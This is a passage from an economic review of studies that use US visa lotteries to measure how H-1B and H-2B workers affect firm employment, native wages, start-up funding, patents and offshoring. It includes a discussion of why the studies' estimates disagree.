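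If the win rate reflects luck, β should stay near zero until October 2007, when the new visa workers could start. Mahajan and colleagues find roughly this pattern. Firms that filled in the form in March and then dropped their plans should have grown less by the second quarter, but employment growth between the first and second quarters was almost unrelated to the win rate (a difference of −0.4%, with a 95% range from about −2.8% to 2.0%). Winners also renewed more visas in 2010, when the first three-year terms ran out, but not in any other year.

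The 2020 lottery is a stronger check because USCIS kept records of the losers that year. Mahajan and colleagues again find that winning firms employed more immigrant graduates, grew more and were more likely to survive, with no clear change in the number of native graduates they employed. These results extend only to 2021 or 2022, and they pool ordinary candidates with holders of US advanced degrees, who had better odds of winning. Still, they make it unlikely that the 2007 findings came from errors in reconstructing who lost.

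### Jobs per lottery win

The table shows how many workers each win in the 2007 lottery added, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors. "Natives" are people born in the United States, and "immigrants" are people born abroad, whatever their citizenship.

| Workers added per win | All firms | 10 or fewer employees | 10 to 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.83 (−0.05 to 1.70) | 1.01 (0.35 to 1.66) | 0.20 (−0.37 to 0.77) |
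| Immigrant graduates | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.44) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.70) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.27) |
| Native graduates | 0.10 (−0.09 to 0.29) | 0.18 (0.00 to 0.35) | 0.04 (−0.14 to 0.22) |
| Workers without a degree | 0.44 (−0.20 to 1.08) | 0.37 (0.08 to 0.66) | −0.01 (−0.36 to 0.34) |

Doran, Gelber and Isen estimate that each extra visa worker displaces 0.17 other workers across all firms and about zero in firms with ten or fewer employees. The range for these smallest firms is −0.66 to 0.65, so one-for-one replacement is unlikely there. The upper limit for all firms is 1.05, so the range just includes one-for-one replacement. The well-known estimate that an extra visa adds 0.83 employees across all firms is therefore weaker evidence than the result for the smallest firms.

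A visa for one immigrant graduate adds only 0.29 immigrant graduates to a firm, possibly because losing firms hired other immigrants instead. Compared with losers, winners employed more young Indian graduates but fewer young Canadian and Mexican ones, who can work in the United States on a separate visa without a lottery. Another possible explanation is that the visa worker replaced an immigrant already at the firm or about to join it. The Census records don't show who holds an H-1B, so Mahajan and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, and the size of the benefit depends on which is right. If losers hired immigrants by other routes, winning added nearly three jobs for each extra immigrant graduate (0.83 ÷ 0.29). If visa workers pushed out other immigrants, some of the crowd-out that Doran and colleagues describe occurred here too.

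In firms with 100 or more employees, Mahajan and colleagues detect no effect on total employment or on either group of graduates. This fits the scarce-specialist argument, but it could also reflect a lack of statistical power, since firms with hundreds of applications all win about half of them. The small effect in firms with 10 to 100 employees is more informative because it suggests that a company doesn't need to be very large to work around a lost visa.

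*Hiring High-Skilled Labor Through Mergers and Acquisitions*, by Chen, Hshieh and Zhang, uses the lotteries to show that firms short of skilled workers buy companies that employ them, especially where labor markets are tight or the law makes it hard to poach staff. Firms would probably not go to that expense if they could hire equally good workers by advertising.

Firms that pay well gain more from winning the lottery. At a firm with average pay, winning the lottery for every application raised employment by about 6%. At a firm with pay one standard deviation above the average, employment rose by about 17%, and the number of native graduates rose by about 5%. Mahajan and colleagues find a similar pattern in firms with high revenue per worker and firms where immigrants made up a large share of the graduates. They suggest that these firms need skills that are hard to find in the domestic labor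 market.

### Survival and revenue

Firms that won all their applications were 2.5 percentage points (1.3 to 3.7) more likely to be operating in a given later year than firms that lost them all. That is about one more surviving firm for every 40. In the 2020 lottery, the difference was 1.6 points.

Mahajan and colleagues also report that winning raised revenue and payroll by more than 20%, but the typical winner probably didn't grow that much. They count closed firms as having zero revenue and use the same transformation that Doran and colleagues apply to patents, which makes a closure look like an enormous fall. If revenue is measured in thousands of dollars, a firm with sales of $2 million has a transformed value of 8.3, and a closed firm has a value of 0. Keeping 2.5% of such firms open would add 0.21 to the average (0.025 × 8.3), which is most of the reported effect of 0.27. Measuring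 revenue in dollars would change the estimated effect. The results for survival and jobs per win don't depend on the transformation.

Among firms that stayed open, winning the lottery raised revenue per worker by an estimated 1.9% and average pay by 1.2%, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero. Mahajan and colleagues cite the rise in pay as evidence against the idea that visa workers are cheap labor. The effect is too small and uncertain to settle that question, although it is the opposite of the fall in pay that Doran and colleagues found.

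Michael Clemens and Ethan Lewis reached a similar conclusion about the H-2B, a temporary visa for less-skilled work that the government has also allocated by lottery. More of those visas would raise production, investment and profits without reducing American employment, according to the American Economic Association's summary of their July 2026 article. Rare expertise can't explain these gains, but firms may also struggle to replace a foreign worker because few local people want the job.

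### Which existing workers gain and lose

Some native graduates can be worse off even if the number employed stays the same. Mahajan and colleagues therefore follow everyone who worked in 2006 at a firm that entered the lottery and had up to 100 employees, including people who later left. The table compares workers whose firm won all its applications with similar workers whose firm lost them all.

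| Workers in 2006 | Change in wages | Change in chance of still being at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant graduates up to 40, recently hired | +5.0% | +2.0 points |
| Native graduates up to 40, recently hired | +4.1% | −0.4 points |
| Immigrant graduates up to 40, longer at the firm | −1.5% | −0.3 points |
| Native graduates up to 40, longer at the firm | −5.4% | −3.6 points |
| Graduates over 40 | +1.3% | −1.1 points |
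| Workers without a degree | +3.1% | −0.1 points |

The clearest losers are young native graduates who had been at the firm for about three years or more, who earned less and were more likely to leave. They made up only 4.2% of the sample, while workers without a degree, whose wages rose, made up 56%. The gain for recently hired natives is only marginally significant. Mahajan and colleagues think these recent hires may have learned from the visa worker or moved into jobs that longer-serving colleagues left.

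These figures probably miss some of the harm. Wage estimates on a logarithmic scale leave out periods when a person earned nothing, so they don't count all the earnings people lose when they lose a job. The estimates also leave out natives whom a firm would have hired if it had lost the lottery, because those people never worked there.

A simple economic model shows why natives can either gain or lose. If a firm employs only graduates, the percentage change in native graduates *N* for each 1% increase in immigrant graduates *I* is

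s_I(ε − σ) ÷ [(1 − s_N)ε + s_Nσ − 1]

Here *s_I* and *s_N* are the shares of revenue that the firm pays to immigrant and native graduates. The elasticity *ε* measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and *σ* measures how easily the firm can substitute one group for the other. If *ε* is larger than *σ*, the firm expands enough to hire more natives as well, but if it is smaller, the firm hires fewer.

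Mahajan and colleagues take *ε* to be 2.92, from earlier research, and estimate *σ* at 4.3 in a fuller model that includes workers without degrees. These values imply that, among young, recently hired graduates, a 10% increase in immigrants is associated with a fall of roughly 2% in natives. The estimate of *σ* is very rough because it depends on an estimated 1.5% fall in the number of these natives at winning firms, with a range from a 4.8% fall to a 1.8% rise.

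### Funding and sales of start-ups

The scarce-specialist argument should apply most strongly to start-ups. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2021, *Management Science*) studies 1,866 start-ups that entered the lotteries of 2007, 2008, 2013 and 2014. The companies come from Crunchbase, a crowd-sourced database of start-ups, and all were private and had already raised money from outside investors. Some entered more than one lottery, so there are 2,570 observations. In 58% of these, the firm had a single application.

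Dimmock and colleagues also estimate the number of visa applications by counting labor condition forms filed in February and March for jobs starting five to six months later. They tested this method on 2017 data, which identify the forms for new hires. The method found 93% of the new-hire forms, and 91% of the forms it selected were for new hires. The average win rate in their sample is 55%, close to the official 56.6%. They can't tell which candidates had better odds because of a US advanced degree, but adjusting for industry, city, year and earlier funding barely changes the results.

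The table shows the effect of winning the lottery, in percentage points, over the three years after the visa worker could start work. The ranges are again calculated from the published statistics.

| Outcome | Average in sample | All wins compared with none | Firms with one application |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outside funding | 44.7% | 9.9 (3.8 to 15.9) | 11.2 (3.3 to 19.1) |
| Funding from venture capital firms | 31.4% | 9.0 (3.3 to 14.8) | Not reported |
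| Stock-market listing, or sale for at least $25 million | 10.3% | 3.2 (−0.2 to 6.6) | 3.7 (−0.2 to 7.6) |
| Stock-market listing | 4.3% | 2.1 (−0.2 to 4.3) | 2.5 (0.2 to 4.8) |

The last column gives the effect of a single visa. One win raised a start-up's chance of new funding by about 11 percentage points, or roughly one more funded company for every nine wins. The effect per extra worker is probably larger, because some start-ups that lost the lottery will have employed an immigrant anyway. If a win adds 0.46 immigrant graduates, as in the smallest firms that Mahajan and colleagues studied, the effect is about 24 points per extra worker. That would be a very large effect for one employee, so the true effect of winning may well be in the lower part of its range.

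Other accounts of this research often give different numbers. Dimmock and colleagues usually describe the effect of raising the win rate by one standard deviation, or 0.44, which is less than half a visa for a firm with one application. An increase of that size raises the chance of a listing or sale by 1.4 percentage points over three years. An earlier version, Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2019), reported a rise of 2.9 percentage points over five years.

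The funding result is the most convincing. Before the lottery, future winners were only one or two percentage points more likely to have raised money than future losers, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap widened to 5 points in the first year after the lottery, 8 by the second and almost 10 by the third. The effects on listings and sales are less certain, since most of their uncertainty ranges include zero.

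Dimmock and colleagues also test whether start-ups benefit because visa workers are cheap. They compare the salary offered to each candidate with the prevailing wage, the legal minimum for the job. Winning raised the chance of funding by almost 17 percentage points in firms that offered relatively high salaries, but by an estimated 3 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the others. If savings on wages explained the benefit, the low-salary firms should have gained more. We would expect their result if their visa workers were easy to replace, so the study supports the scarce-specialist argument for only some of the start-ups.

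### Patents and citations of start-ups

Start-ups that won the lottery also obtained more patents. Dimmock and colleagues count granted patents that firms applied for in the three years after the visa worker could start. They find that a firm winning all of its lottery entries rather than none raises ln(1 + patents) by 0.11 (about 0.02 to 0.20).

How many patents this represents depends on which firms obtain them. Only a third of the start-ups obtained any, and fewer than 1% accounted for half the total. A firm's first patent raises ln(1 + patents) by 0.69, so an increase of 0.11 could mean that about one winner in six obtained a first patent it would not otherwise have had. For firms with a single application, the estimate is 0.09, or about one in eight, and the range just includes zero. Poisson regression, another standard method, models the number of patents directly and implies an increase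 of 68%. This figure may be so high because the method gives more weight to firms with many patents. Both methods indicate that patents increased, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

Dimmock and colleagues find some increase in total citations, after adjusting for the age and technology of each patent, but no clear change in citations per patent. The winning firms seem to have produced more inventions of about the same importance. More of their patents also named new inventors whom software classified as probably Indian or Chinese, the two largest nationalities among H-1B workers. This suggests the people they hired did some of the inventing, although the software can't distinguish a visa worker from a US citizen with an Indian or Chinese name.

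*The role of high-skilled foreign labor in startup performance* (Chen, Hshieh and Zhang, 2021) studies start-ups backed by venture capital. Winning more visas in the lottery improved their financial performance, their chance of a stock-market listing, and the quantity and quality of their innovation. A separate analysis, which doesn't use a lottery, finds that start-ups that had employed H-1B workers suffered permanent damage after the visa cap was cut in 2004. The paper concludes that these workers have skills that are difficult to replace, according to a summary in City University of Hong Kong's *Research Snapshots*.

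The 2004 comparison is weaker evidence, because start-ups that had relied on visa workers may have been on a different path from the rest. Dimmock and colleagues also criticize the lottery analysis in a 2019 draft of the paper. That analysis compared winners with a group that included start-ups that had never applied, and it combined nine years of data, so some outcomes it attributed to a lottery came before that lottery. Including start-ups that never applied could make visas look far more valuable than they are. In Crunchbase, 45% of start-ups that applied for visas went on to raise more money, compared with 33% of those that didn't apply, a gap about as large as the estimated effect of winning.

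## Why the lottery studies disagree

Doran and colleagues find that a lottery win lowers total employment by about half a worker in firms with ten or fewer employees, while Mahajan and colleagues find that it raises employment in such firms by one worker. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in a thousand comparisons, so the studies must differ in their firms, records or methods. The patent results also conflict, but they are easier to reconcile.

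The table puts the jobs results on one scale, the change in total employment per win, with 95% ranges in parentheses.

| Study and lottery | Firms | Measure of winning | Jobs per win, 10 or fewer employees | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues, 2005–2006 | 2,750 last-day applicants | Wins minus expected wins, exact records | −0.52 (−1.15 to 0.11) | No effect detected |
| Doran and colleagues, April 2007 | Winners and inferred losers | Wins minus expected wins, losers inferred | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.27) | No increase |
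| Mahajan and colleagues, April 2007 | About 20,000 (13,500 for jobs) | Win rate, losers inferred | 1.01 (0.35 to 1.66) | Not studied |
| Mahajan and colleagues, 2020 | About 33,000 | Win rate, exact records | Employment rose, no figure per win | Not studied |
| Dimmock and colleagues, 2007, 2008, 2013, 2014 | 1,866 funded start-ups | Win rate, losers inferred | Not studied | ln(1 + patents) rose by 0.11 |

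### Late applicants

Mahajan and colleagues think the results are compatible. Because the lotteries of 2005 and 2006 covered only the last day of filing, firms in them could have won visas earlier in the season. Using USCIS records, they identified nearly the same firms that Doran and colleagues had studied and counted the visas those firms already had. In the regular lottery for fiscal 2006, 63% of firms had already won approval for at least one new visa worker that season, compared with 59% for fiscal 2007. In April 2007, by contrast, a firm that lost all its entries got nobody from the main part of the cap. On this account, the older lotteries mostly measure the effect of one more visa at a firm that already has some, while the 2007 lottery often measures the effect of having any at all.

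Doran and colleagues finished their paper before this explanation appeared, but two of their results can be used to test it. They split their smallest firms into 377 that had also applied earlier in the season and 340 that applied only on the last day. Crowd-out was 1.80 (0.56 to 3.05) among firms that had also applied earlier and 1.00 (0.40 to 1.60) among the rest. The difference is in the direction Mahajan and colleagues would predict, but could easily be due to chance. Even the lower figure is well above Mahajan and colleagues' own estimate for firms of this size, which implies crowd-out of about zero. Earlier visas therefore account for perhaps a third of the gap between the two papers.

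The comparison by application date is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It covers only firms that filed all their applications of a given type on a single day, which means that few of them had other new visas to use instead. Crowd-out in the smallest firms was still about 1.5.

Dimmock and colleagues also argue that firms would have applied for important workers well before the cap filled, so the last-day lotteries may have involved the least valuable candidates. Doran and colleagues can check this in firms that filed both early and on the last day. The last-day candidates had almost the same offered salaries as the earlier ones (0.4% lower, with a standard error of 0.9%) and were about as likely to have a higher degree. Employers may know more about candidates than salaries and degrees show, but there is no sign that they left their weaker candidates until last.

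A scarcity of skilled workers in one particular year is a weak explanation for the disagreement. Mahajan and colleagues point out that the cap filled at once in 2007, which suggests that skilled workers were scarcer than in the two years before. However, the new visa workers arrived just before a recession, when replacements should have become easier to find, and the gap between winners and losers lasted through 2011. Employment also rose at firms that won in 2020, whose visa workers arrived as the labor market was tightening.

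### Exact records and inferred losers

Both teams studied the April 2007 lottery, where late filing can't explain any difference. Mahajan and colleagues note that their estimates fall within the range Doran and colleagues report for that lottery. This is true for firms of all sizes taken together, where their estimate for total employment is 0.83 and the range is −0.42 to 1.14, but not for the smallest firms, where the ranges in the table don't overlap.

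The two teams measure luck differently. Doran and colleagues subtract expected wins from actual wins. Suppose half of all applications win. A firm with one application then ends up half a visa above or below its expected number, while a firm with 400 applications typically ends up about 10 visas above or below (√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10). A firm's influence on the estimate grows with the square of this gap, so the larger firm counts as much as 400 firms with one application each. Mahajan and colleagues instead use the win rate, which luck typically shifts by 2.5 percentage points for the larger firm and 50 for the smaller one. The larger firm then has 1/400 of the smaller one's influence.

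This difference matters because nobody knows exactly who lost in 2007. If an employer with 400 real applications had also completed 100 spare labor condition forms, subtracting expected wins could make it look dozens of visas unluckier than it was, an error larger than any luck it was likely to have. Mahajan and colleagues drop firms whose forms and wins are an unlikely match, while Doran and colleagues keep them. The range of 0.17 to 0.27 is also suspiciously narrow for firms whose headcounts vary so much, probably because a few employers with very many forms dominate the estimate. Errors from spare forms would tend to pull the estimated effect on total employment toward zero, whereas dropouts among the apparent losers would push Mahajan and colleagues' estimate up.

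Dimmock and colleagues criticize Doran and colleagues for counting forms filed in March and April 2007. In 2017, the first year the forms identified new hires, start-ups filed 32% of them in February, 64% in March and only 0.5% in April. Mahajan and colleagues also start counting in March, but report that starting in January or February makes little difference.

The best evidence that such errors didn't create the growth Mahajan and colleagues found comes from the 2020 lottery, which has exact records. Employment at winning firms rose by roughly the same percentage as in 2007. The main weakness of this evidence is that firms recruiting holders of US advanced degrees had better odds of winning and may grow faster anyway.

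### Very large firms

Neither team has useful evidence about large companies. Doran and colleagues' range for average crowd-out across all firms is too wide to be informative. Mahajan and colleagues' "all firms" estimate comes almost entirely from firms with fewer than 100 employees, which make up about three-quarters of their sample.

Limits on extreme values don't explain why Doran and colleagues find crowd-out in small firms. In firms with ten or fewer employees, the average without those limits shows even more crowd-out, 3.58 (0.69 to 6.48).

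### Tax and Census records

Both teams count people on employers' payrolls and exclude contractors, but the size of the result still depends on which records are used. Using worker records from 25 states, Mahajan and colleagues find that winning every application raises employment by 8.6% (1.7% to 15.5%). Using the national business records, they find an increase of 5.0% (−0.5% to 10.5%). If jobs per win shrank in proportion, the estimate for all firms would fall from 0.83 to about 0.5. This calculation is rough because the two datasets cover different firms and measure employment at different times of year.

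How each study defines a firm may matter more. Doran and colleagues treat each employer tax number as a firm, while Mahajan and colleagues combine all the businesses under one owner. A ten-person subsidiary of a large company is therefore a small firm in the tax data and part of a large firm in the Census data. If large companies can easily replace a lost candidate, such subsidiaries would raise crowd-out among the "small" firms in the tax data. Neither team reports how common these subsidiaries are.

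### Length of follow-up

The length of follow-up doesn't explain why the studies disagree about jobs. Mahajan and colleagues find that employment rose as soon as the visa workers could start. Doran and colleagues find crowd-out of 1.52 in the smallest firms over the first year and 1.64 over the first three.

The effect on firm survival is less clear. Doran and colleagues found no evidence that winning affected whether a firm stayed in business, but their sample was probably too small to detect the 2.5-point increase that Mahajan and colleagues report. For unusually fast growth, another yes-or-no outcome, their range in the smallest firms extended about 4 points either side of the estimate. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* uses the lotteries for fiscal 2014 and 2015 and finds that winning helped technology firms up to five years old survive but had no significant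 effect on older firms.

Doran and colleagues follow firms' patents through the eighth year after the lottery, while Dimmock and colleagues follow them for three years. The longer period is less of an advantage than it seems because Doran and colleagues count only patents granted by 2013, so they miss many applications filed in the last few years of the period. Still, their estimates are close to zero in the early years too, so the length of follow-up can't explain why they found no increase.

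Some of the funding and patents that Dimmock and colleagues attribute to a start-up's lottery win may come from later hires, since they find that winners applied for more H-1B workers in the following years. In the broader sample of Mahajan and colleagues, winners received slightly fewer new visas than losers in 2008 and 2009, perhaps because the losers applied again.

### Start-ups and ordinary employers

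The studies disagree about patents in large part because they cover different firms. About 32% of the start-ups that Dimmock and colleagues studied obtained a patent from applications filed within three years. Judging by the average that Doran and colleagues report, at most about 1.1% of the smallest firms in the tax data obtained one in a typical year.

The jobs differ as well. Most H-1B applications in the mid-2000s were for "systems analysis and programming". Doran and colleagues compared the salaries in the regular applications with average pay for computer occupations in the same state. The visa workers earned about $7,600 more than computer support specialists but $28,600 less than software engineers who write applications. Doran and colleagues conclude that few of them did creative work. The comparison probably overstates the point, because the typical candidate was about 30 and the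 averages include people with decades of experience. Still, it helps explain why a typical visa might not lead to a patent.

Another lottery study, Wu's *Skilled Immigration and Firm-Level Innovation*, supports this account. It compares firms that entered the same number of candidates but won different numbers of visas. Winning more visas didn't significantly increase patent applications or grants. Wu also finds that employers use the program heavily in industries, occupations and firms where patenting is low. That could explain a small average effect, but it also makes any effect harder to detect.

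The two sets of results are compatible even among firms that already patent. An increase of 0.11 in ln(1 + patents) corresponds to about 0.14 on Doran and colleagues' scale if it comes from firms obtaining their first patent. Their lottery estimate for firms with earlier patents ranges from −0.30 to 0.19, which includes that value. Some of their other methods give much narrower ranges around zero, but those methods heavily weight companies with many visas, where one more worker would raise the number of patents by only a tiny percentage.

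### How large an effect a lottery can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. If every firm enters one candidate, the smallest effect a lottery can reliably detect on the share of firms with a patent is roughly

2.8 × √[q(1 − q) ÷ (N × P(1 − P))]

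Here *q* is the share of firms that would patent anyway, *N* is the number of firms, and *P* is the share that win.

Suppose that 1,000 firms enter, half win, and 2% would patent even without a visa. The standard error is √[(0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)], or about 0.9 percentage points, so the smallest detectable effect is 2.5 points. A visa would have to more than double the share of firms that patent for researchers to detect the effect reliably. The table shows how the smallest detectable effect changes with the number of firms and the odds of winning.

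| Firms | Share that win | Share that patent anyway | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 32% | 8.3 points, or 26% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 2.5 points, or 124% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 2% | 6.3 points, or 316% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 2% | 0.5 points, or 25% |

The third row resembles the regular lottery for fiscal 2006, where 3.8% of applications won. With such uneven odds, 1,000 firms provide about as much information as 154 firms in a lottery with even odds. Dimmock and colleagues make this criticism of the older lotteries. Doran and colleagues reply that uneven odds don't bias the estimates and that the uncertainty ranges already reflect the lost precision. They are right, but a reader has to look at those ranges and not just at the absence of a significant effect.

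In the smallest firms, Doran and colleagues estimate that winning the lottery changed the yearly probability of obtaining any patent by −0.10 percentage points (−0.41 to 0.20). Given that range, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.44 points. At most 1.1% of these firms patented in a typical year, so an increase had to be at least 40% to be reliably detected.

The study of small firms could probably have detected an effect as large as the highest estimate for start-ups, a 68% increase in patents. If the share of small firms with a patent rose by 68% from a base of only 0.5%, it would rise by 0.34 percentage points, which is outside the study's range. Either visas increase patenting more at funded start-ups than at ordinary small employers, or the start-up estimate is too high.

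### The lottery for seasonal workers

The H-2B visa, for temporary and mostly seasonal jobs, provides a comparison with better records. For *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers*, Clemens and Lewis (2022) surveyed firms that had entered the H-2B lottery. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before receiving any responses, so they couldn't pick the analysis with the most striking result.

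The lottery began after a surge of applications crashed a Department of Labor server in 2019. The department now randomly assigns applications to groups A, B, C and so on, and processes the groups in that order. Firms in group A can usually hire nearly everyone they ask for, while firms in later groups often can't. For the second half of 2022, employers requested 136,555 workers but 33,000 visas were available, according to the American Economic Association's *Winning the visa lottery* (2026), a summary of the published article.

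The final study covers 472 firms from the 2021 and 2022 lotteries. Losing the lottery cut a firm's H-2B workforce roughly in half. Clemens and Lewis report their results as elasticities, the percentage change in an outcome when H-2B employment rises by 1%. The elasticity was about 0.20 for revenue and between 1.5 and 2.1 for investment. The effect on US employment was zero or positive, and in rural firms the elasticity was 0.61. An earlier version, based on the 2021 lottery alone, gave similar but less certain results, with elasticities of 0.16 for production and 0.10 for US employment. The employment estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

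These results show that a firm can shrink when it loses foreign workers, even in the H-2B program, where 98% of jobs don't require a high-school education. A traveling carnival without enough staff visits fewer cities, and a fishing business misses part of the salmon season. But many H-2B jobs last only a few months, so an employer that can't fill them in time misses the season, whereas a software firm that loses one candidate can keep looking or enter the same person in the lottery again next spring.

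The estimates also suggest that skilled workers are easier to replace than H-2B workers. The American Economic Association puts the elasticity of substitution between H-2B and US workers at 0.8 to 2.2, well below the 4.3 that Mahajan and colleagues estimate for immigrant and native graduates. The H-2B results therefore can't show that H-1B workers have skills their employers couldn't find elsewhere, and they provide no evidence about patents.

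### What is resolved and what would settle the rest

The teams' findings on native workers are closer than their headline numbers make them seem. In the smallest firms, Doran and colleagues estimate that a lottery win changes the number of US citizens employed by 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.19), though their citizenship data have weaknesses. Mahajan and colleagues find, if anything, a small increase in native graduates. In both studies, any crowd-out appears to fall mainly on other immigrants. The patent results are also compatible, because the start-up estimates don't cover all H-1B employers and the null result for small firms doesn't prove that visas never lead to inventions.

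The effect on total employment in small firms remains unresolved. Mahajan and colleagues have already identified nearly all the firms in the older lotteries, so they could apply their method to those firms in the Census data. If they found no crowd-out, the studies would disagree because of their records or methods, but if they still found it, differences in the firms or years would be the more likely reason.

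A second test would follow the candidates. Employers name each candidate when they register, and tax records show where people work. Linking these records would show how many losing candidates worked for the same firm anyway, how many went to another US employer, and how many never came. Researchers could then explain why a win adds only 0.29 immigrant graduates.

The 2020 lottery is the obvious one to study for effects on patents, since its records of winners and losers are now public. If each of its 33,000 firms had entered one candidate, 40% had won and 2% would have patented without winning, researchers could detect an increase as small as about 0.44 percentage points, or 22%. Patent examiners have already decided many of the applications those firms filed in the first three years after the lottery.

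## The case that visa limits move skilled work abroad

The lottery studies count jobs on US payrolls. If a company loses the lottery and hires its candidate in Vancouver instead, US records show one fewer job, even though the company employs the same person. Critics of visa limits say that refusing a visa often moves a job abroad in this way instead of opening it to an American.

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2020; published in *Management Science* as Glennon 2024) tested whether visa limits led US multinationals to move skilled work abroad. The evidence that heavy users of visas hired more people abroad is fairly strong, but the often-quoted estimate of how many jobs move abroad for each refused visa is much less certain.

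### Multinationals after the cap fell

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, surveys US companies about their foreign affiliates, the companies they own abroad. Glennon linked its records on 2,263 multinationals from 1994 to 2014 to their visa paperwork. The cut in the cap in fiscal year 2004 hurt companies that relied on H-1B workers and left others almost untouched. Glennon measures reliance by the number of labor condition applications a company filed in 2001 per 100 US employees, and estimates

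ln(A) = firm + country + year + β(D × P) + ε

Here *A* is the number of people a company's affiliates employ in one country in one year, *D* is the company's reliance on visas in 2001, and *P* is one from 2004 onward and zero before. The company, country and year terms remove lasting differences between companies and between countries, as well as shocks common to all companies in a given year. The coefficient β measures how much more employment grew after the cut at affiliates whose parent company relied on visas.

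Employment in foreign affiliates rose about 31% more at the companies most reliant on visas than at companies that had filed no applications (95% range 10% to 57%). Glennon reports 27%, which is the difference in logarithms before conversion to a percentage. Reliance on visas did not predict affiliate growth in 2002 or 2003, but it did after the cut, and the gap widened over the following decade.

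Nearly all of the increase came from companies with at least 1.6 visa applications per 100 US employees. Glennon detects no effect at companies that relied less on visas. The average multinational had filed 0.18 applications per 100 employees and 72% had filed none, so the result applies to a minority of multinationals. It still holds when Glennon drops the 50 heaviest users, so it isn't driven by just a few companies.

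The main rival explanation is the growth of software work in India. Companies with many H-1B programmers had good reasons to expand there regardless of the cap. Glennon adjusts for the growth of each industry and, in a separate test, for the growth of each country, and the result holds. But those adjustments would miss software work in India if it grew faster than both Indian affiliates and software companies generally. The effect shrinks but doesn't disappear when Glennon leaves out India, China and Canada, which is better evidence against the rival explanation.

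### Jobs abroad per unfilled position

To estimate how many jobs moved, Glennon uses the lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008. For each company, the measure of unmet demand is

(labor condition applications for capped visas − capped visas received) ÷ US employees

Each additional unfilled position per 100 US employees raised employment at existing foreign affiliates by an estimated 12% to 16% between 2005 and the 2011–2014 period. Glennon converts this into 0.42 affiliate jobs per unfilled position, and the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025) gives the same figure in its summary of the study. The standard errors of the growth estimates suggest a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.75 jobs. For companies that operated in at least 15 countries, the estimate is 0.93 jobs.

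Glennon finds no effect on the companies' US employment. On these figures, a company that wanted ten visa workers and got five would hire about two people abroad and grow by seven employees instead of ten. The US employment result is the most direct evidence that Americans don't get the jobs visa workers would have filled, but it is weak because the average company in the data had almost 7,800 employees, too many for a few replacement hires to be detectable.

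The figure of 0.42 also reflects how much companies rely on visas, not just their luck in the lottery. Suppose two companies each enter 100 candidates and win half, but one has 1,000 US employees and the other has 10,000. Unfilled positions then equal 5% of employment at the smaller company and 0.5% at the larger one, although both had the same luck. Chance would typically move the smaller company's figure by only half a percentage point. Glennon adjusts for the number of applications, but that doesn't remove the gap here because both companies submitted the same number. Glennon acknowledges that the estimate mixes luck with reliance on visas, and it therefore shares some of the weaknesses of the comparison around 2004. Using each company's win rate, as Mahajan and colleagues do, would isolate the luck.

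Other problems could make the 0.42 figure too low. Companies file spare labor condition applications, so Glennon probably counts some positions as unfilled that never existed. The figure also leaves out affiliates in countries a company entered later, as well as foreign multinationals, which can keep a rejected candidate at their headquarters abroad.

### Researchers, inventions and destinations

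The table shows how much affiliate employment grew after 2004 for each additional application per 100 US employees, based on comparing more and less reliant companies. The percentages and ranges come from Glennon's coefficients.

| Affiliates in the comparison | Growth in employment (95% range) |
|---|---|
| All countries | 6.3% (2.7% to 10.1%) |
| India and China | 25.0% (17.4% to 33.0%) |
| Canada | 11.1% (2.2% to 20.7%) |
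| All other countries | 4.9% (1.5% to 8.6%) |
| Existing affiliates, research and development staff | 5.5% (2.5% to 8.6%) |
| Existing affiliates, other staff | −0.1% (−3.9% to 3.9%) |

Glennon suggests two reasons for this pattern. Workers from India and China accounted for 85% of H-1B petitions, so companies can hire engineers in those countries whom they would otherwise have brought to the United States. In Canada, companies are probably hiring immigrants too, because Canada admits skilled workers more readily than the United States does.

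At existing affiliates, only research staff increased. When Glennon includes countries that companies entered later, other staff also increased, perhaps because new laboratories work closely with production. Across the 25 countries with the most activity, about 4% of non-users had started research in a given country by 2013, and heavy visa users were about 10 percentage points more likely to have done so.

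Glennon measured where companies employed researchers but not where inventions or patents came from. If ideas spread mostly to people nearby, as a large literature suggests, Canada gains some of the benefit when an American company moves a research team to Toronto, but the company still owns what the team invents. Visa limits could therefore weaken the United States as a place to do research while doing much less harm to its largest companies. US multinationals still did 85% of their research at home in 2018, measured by spending.

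### Canada after the denials of 2017

In 2017 the US government made H-1B visas harder to get without changing the cap. In new memos, USCIS demanded more proof that a job required a degree, began reviewing renewals as closely as new applications, and questioned jobs at clients' offices. Denials rose from about 6% of applications in 2016 to 16% in 2018. By the end of 2018, USCIS had approved about 140,000 fewer applications than the earlier trend implied. In 2018 and 2019, Canada admitted about 76,000 more skilled immigrants than expected.

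Brinatti and Guo (2023), in *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy*, test whether the US denials caused the Canadian increase. They divide potential migrants into groups by nationality and occupation, and calculate each group's exposure as

US denial rate for the occupation × US share of the group's applications to the two countries

For visa renewals and similar cases, the denial rate reached 18% in computer occupations but only 4% in health occupations. Indian computer scientists were also more exposed than French ones, because they were 60% more likely to choose the United States over Canada.

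Applications to Canada grew faster in the more exposed groups, and only after the memos. Brinatti and Guo estimate that a 10-percentage-point rise in the US denial rate increased Canadian applications by 30% (roughly 12% to 48%). They adjust for changes that affected a whole occupation or a whole nationality, so neither a computing boom nor a general rise in Indian emigration can explain the result.

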